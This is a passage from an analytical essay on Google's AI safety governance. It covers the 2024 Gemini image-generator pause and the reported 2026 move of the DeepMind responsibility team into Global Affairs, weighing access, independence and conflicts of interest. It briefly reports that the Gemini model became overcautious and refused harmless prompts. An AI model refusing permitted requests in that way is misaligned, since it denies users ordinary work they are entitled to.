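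Argon's safety report has about 15 pages on manipulation, 12 on weapons and 7 on cybersecurity. Length is a poor guide to quality, and Google still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. Manipulation is hard to assess partly because persuasion is often harmless or useful. A model that persuades a smoker to quit uses some of the same skills as one that persuades a voter to believe a lie, so testers have to judge the setting and the result as well as the skill.

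### What a developer can control after release

In remarks attributed to her, King also says that the public expects a lot of a company it trusts, even when a product is experimental, and compares an AI developer to a knife maker, who cannot control how people use a knife but can cover the blade and warn them.

In February 2024, users found that Gemini's new image generator added ethnic diversity where it was historically inaccurate, for example in pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Others complained that it refused to draw white people. Google paused the generation of all images of people on February 22. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Google Search, explained the next day that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and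 refused harmless prompts. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, and Google began to restore it that August.

Google candidly explained the cause but not why it had missed the problem, which users found with ordinary requests within weeks of the launch. The Frontier Safety Framework, published three months later, would not have caught it because it covers only severe harm. Catching failures like this one is the job of the people who run the company's everyday tests of content and fairness and those who decide whether the results are good enough. There is no public evidence of what King advised before the launch or during the pause.

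The pause also shows where the knife comparison fails. A knife maker loses control of a knife once it is sold, but Google runs Gemini on its own computers, so it could switch off one feature for everyone within days. It can also watch for signs of misuse, close an account, repair a safeguard or withdraw a model. These powers are imperfect, since a careful attacker can make each request look innocent, and close monitoring reduces users' privacy to some extent. But they give Google a continuing responsibility, and providing the equivalent of a knife's cover and warning is not enough to meet it.

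The comparison fits Google's Gemma models much better. Google publishes their weights, so anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards and run it where Google can't monitor it. Google cannot recall those copies, so it has to take most of its precautions against harm before release. The framework still allows Google to publish the weights of a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

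## The 2026 transfer of the responsibility team out of Google DeepMind

King's team runs some of the tests Google relies on before it releases a model. In late August 2026, when the team was still part of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move its roughly 90 people to Global Affairs in early September. Woo had seen an internal email announcing the change and discussions on staff message boards. A free-expression nonprofit (Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*) and an e-commerce newsletter (Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026)) summarized her report. The summaries agree on the main facts, but both rely on Woo, so neither independently confirms her account.

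The team tests whether models could help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect the people who use them, including psychologically. The transfer could affect these two kinds of work differently. Staff testing for weapons risks need access to a model before its release, and usually some help from its developers in getting its best performance. Researchers studying users can do much of their work after launch, but their results may embarrass the company.

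Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous online digest, reports that the safety teams working on model behavior, privacy and security remain in Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence on its own, but if it is right, the people who test a model for weapons risks no longer work beside its developers, although those who shape its behavior still do.

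### The August leadership changes

The laboratory's leadership changed on August 5, three weeks before the news of the transfer. Hassabis gave up daily management to become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. According to Pichai and Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu's job covers Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the responsibility team in his message to staff.

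Kavukcuoglu inherited a late product. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, then missed that date and another in mid-July. Several leading researchers, including Gemini's co-lead, had left for competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Pichai told staff that the laboratory had to "continue to move fast." A manager who has missed several deadlines has more reason to resent a review that might cause another delay, but none of this shows that Google wanted less testing.

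Three of the laboratory's engineers told Nolan that it was losing some of its independence because Google had not appointed a new chief executive for it. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California and said Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The news about King's team came less than three weeks later. Blueprint for Free Speech describes the transfer as part of a wider integration of the laboratory with the rest of Google.

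The transfer fits the engineers' account better than the spokesperson's, although it doesn't strictly contradict either. A laboratory can still choose its own research after losing the team that checks its products. But King's team also does research, and its studies of chatbot users now belong to a division that the promise of autonomy did not cover.

It is unclear who proposed the transfer. Kavukcuoglu was familiar with King's kind of work, since he was the first author of the company's account of how outside advice shaped the release of AlphaFold 2. Google may have planned the move before he took charge, as a reorganization of this size usually takes more than three weeks to arrange.

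### What the staff objected to

Members of the team told managers that they would see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, and so might not know which research questions to ask. For example, if researchers hear early that the developers are training a model to remember months of conversation, they can study whether people become too attached to it before anyone outside has used it, instead of only measuring the effects after launch.

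A promise of access may not solve this. Google can give testers a copy of every finished model, but much of what they need to know is shared informally. A developer might mention over lunch that a half-trained model did something odd, and nobody would think to put it in a report for another division. Timing also matters. Google released new versions of its Flash model about three weeks apart in the summer of 2026, so a tester who learned of a change a week late would lose a third of the time before the next version.

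Staff also feared that they would become worse at detecting threats, including, according to DIGITIMES, cybersecurity threats in new models. A small loss of attention to these threats could be harmful, since an earlier Gemini model had already reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks.

Their other worry was independence. Some of the team thought that working in Google's lobbying division would compromise their research.

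Some were alarmed enough to ask for transfers to research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, and the company refused. The requests show that the objections went beyond complaints on a message board, though people may also have had ordinary career reasons for wanting to stay in a famous research laboratory. Google had a reason to refuse, because losing the team's most worried members at the start might also have meant losing its most careful ones. But refusing transfers doesn't stop people from leaving Google. Nolan describes competitors aggressively poaching the laboratory's researchers, so an unhappy tester with the right skills could probably find another job.

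Staff made these predictions before the move, and it is not known how many of the 90 people shared them. But those who made them knew how the tests worked and how much of their information came from being nearby.

### King's assurances and Google's reason

King reportedly used an internal email to reassure the team about its focus, access to Google DeepMind, computing resources, headcount and ability to publish outside the company. These were sensible topics to cover because a company can weaken a safety team without abolishing it, by giving it other work, leaving vacancies unfilled, or holding its papers in review until the results no longer interest anyone.

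Daily News reports that the team will still be able to use the laboratory's computing resources. This matters especially for weapons testing, because testers have to run a large model many times and in many ways to find out what it can do.

King doesn't control most of what the email covers. Kavukcuoglu's laboratory has the models and the computers. The head of Global Affairs can presumably decide how many people the team may hire, and may have a say in what it publishes. King may have obtained firm agreements from both before she wrote to her staff. If she didn't, her assurances were closer to a statement of what she would fight for.

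Outsiders can check some of these assurances more easily than others. They can count the team's papers and notice if the awkward ones stop appearing. Headcount is harder to check, but people who leave often announce it. The assurance about access matters most to the weapons tests, and outsiders are least able to verify it.

Google responded that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that putting the responsibility teams closer together would help them "inform safety" across what it builds.

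There is a reasonable case for the transfer. Google's trust and safety staff see how people misuse its products, and King's team tries to predict misuse before a release, so each could learn from the other. For example, if a filter keeps missing one type of request, the testers could add that type to their next round. King and Richardson, who led trust and safety, had already co-signed the February post on responsible AI.

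But Google's reason does not answer the main objection. The staff were worried about their distance from the Gemini developers, and Google replied that they would be closer to other responsibility teams. The role of helping to "inform" safety is also modest, because information, like the council's recommendations, helps only if the people who decide on a release want to use it.

### What Google did in 2022 and 2024

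Google had moved its responsibility teams several times before. One of them, Responsible Innovation, checked projects across the company against the AI Principles. The *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says that Google had expanded the team and put it in the Office of Compliance and Integrity for "more centralized governance."

In January 2024 Jen Gennai, the founder and leader of Google's Responsible Innovation team, left suddenly, and Google transferred 90% of the team's staff to its trust and safety team within Global Affairs. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the change left employees questioning whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. This is the closest precedent for King's team, which was due to move to the same division two and a half years later. The comparison is imperfect because Responsible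 Innovation reviewed projects throughout Google and had less need to work closely with the people building any particular model.

That April, Google moved other teams in the opposite direction. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research, a separate division, would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." He expected the changes to clarify responsibility and strengthen the flow of information between models, products and users.

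On its face, this reason counts against the 2026 transfer. If being close to the developers helped in 2024, it should have helped in 2026 too, perhaps more, since the models were more capable and new versions were arriving faster. In its public statement on the transfer, Google does not explain what had changed.

In the same 2024 message, however, Pichai said that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to trust and safety, where it was "investing more in AI testing and evals." So Google was already placing researchers near the models and at least some of the testing in a central team. It could argue that King's team mostly does testing, and that the 2026 transfer completes the earlier change.

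That argument works for some tests. Checking whether a finished chatbot gives hateful answers requires only the chatbot and a good set of questions, and a central team can apply the same standard to every Google product. Weapons testing is more like research, because the testers have to work out what a new model might be capable of and depend on the developers to tell them how it differs from the last one. Pichai's reason from 2024 is still a good argument against moving this part of the team's work. It is a weaker argument against moving studies of how people use a chatbot after its release, which trust and safety staff may be better placed to support.

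The 2024 changes also make it harder to treat any single transfer as proof of Google's intentions. The company has given a plausible reason each time, first for centralizing, then for moving closer to the models, then for centralizing again. Frequent moves are also disruptive, because a team that keeps changing managers has to keep rebuilding the relationships through which it hears about problems.

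### Whether distance could make the team more independent

Companies often separate the people who check work from the people who do it, because an internal auditor who reported to the head of the department under audit would have a reason to be gentle. King's team might likewise speak more freely in Global Affairs than under an executive whose main job is to deliver Gemini. This argument is stronger after the August changes, with the laboratory under pressure to catch up, than it would have been a few years earlier.

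However, this depends on where the team goes, and moving it to Global Affairs replaces one conflict of interest with another. Auditors usually have a line to the board, which has no stake in making one department look good, but Global Affairs has an interest in making Google as a whole look good to governments. If the team found that a Gemini model could help with a biological weapon, the laboratory might worry about a delay, and Global Affairs might worry about new regulation.

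The new conflict is probably worse for the studies of chatbots' psychological effects. If the team found that Gemini makes some lonely users lonelier, legislators and lawyers would want to read the finding, and the division that deals with legislators would have a say in whether and how the team published it. Weapons tests are less affected because everyone at Google has a reason to avoid contributing to an attack, and even a fully independent tester would keep the most dangerous details private.

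Google DeepMind had already put policy and safety under one executive before the transfer. Stanford's profile *Tom Lue* describes him as the laboratory's vice president of frontier AI global affairs, in charge of its legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. King's team may not have reported to Lue, but the arrangement weakens the idea that safety work at the laboratory was free of policy interests until September. Unlike Lue's policy staff, who served the laboratory, Global Affairs serves a company that wants many other things from governments.

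Distance would help more if the team also had powers such as a right to see any model during training, a budget that neither division could cut alone, a direct route to Alphabet's board, and a right to publish. King's assurances touched on several of these subjects, but a manager's assurance is weaker than a rule, and a later reorganization can undo it.

### After the planned move

It is still unclear whether the assurances have held or whether anyone left over the transfer. Google's safety documents from the autumn contain only hints. The company was still publishing this kind of work in October, when its report on Gemini 4 Argon covered weapons and manipulation at length. But Google announced Argon within weeks of the planned transfer, and the testers had probably designed many of the tests while King's team was still part of Google DeepMind.

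Gemini 4 Carbon, which became widely available in November, is a better case to watch. Its missing model card is weak evidence that the transfer did harm, because Google also published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card late, when King's team was still in Google DeepMind. A clearer sign of trouble would be a future report with less thorough weapons tests, or one in which the testers say they had less time with the model.

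Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page still listed King as co-chair of the council in March 2026, but it is unclear whether she kept that seat, or her title, after the transfer. If she did keep the seat, one of the council's chairs now reports to someone other than the head of the laboratory it reviews, which might make it easier for her to recommend a delay. If she has left the council, it has lost the person who connected it most directly to the weapons tests, and its remaining chair, Ibrahim, is also the laboratory's chief operating officer.
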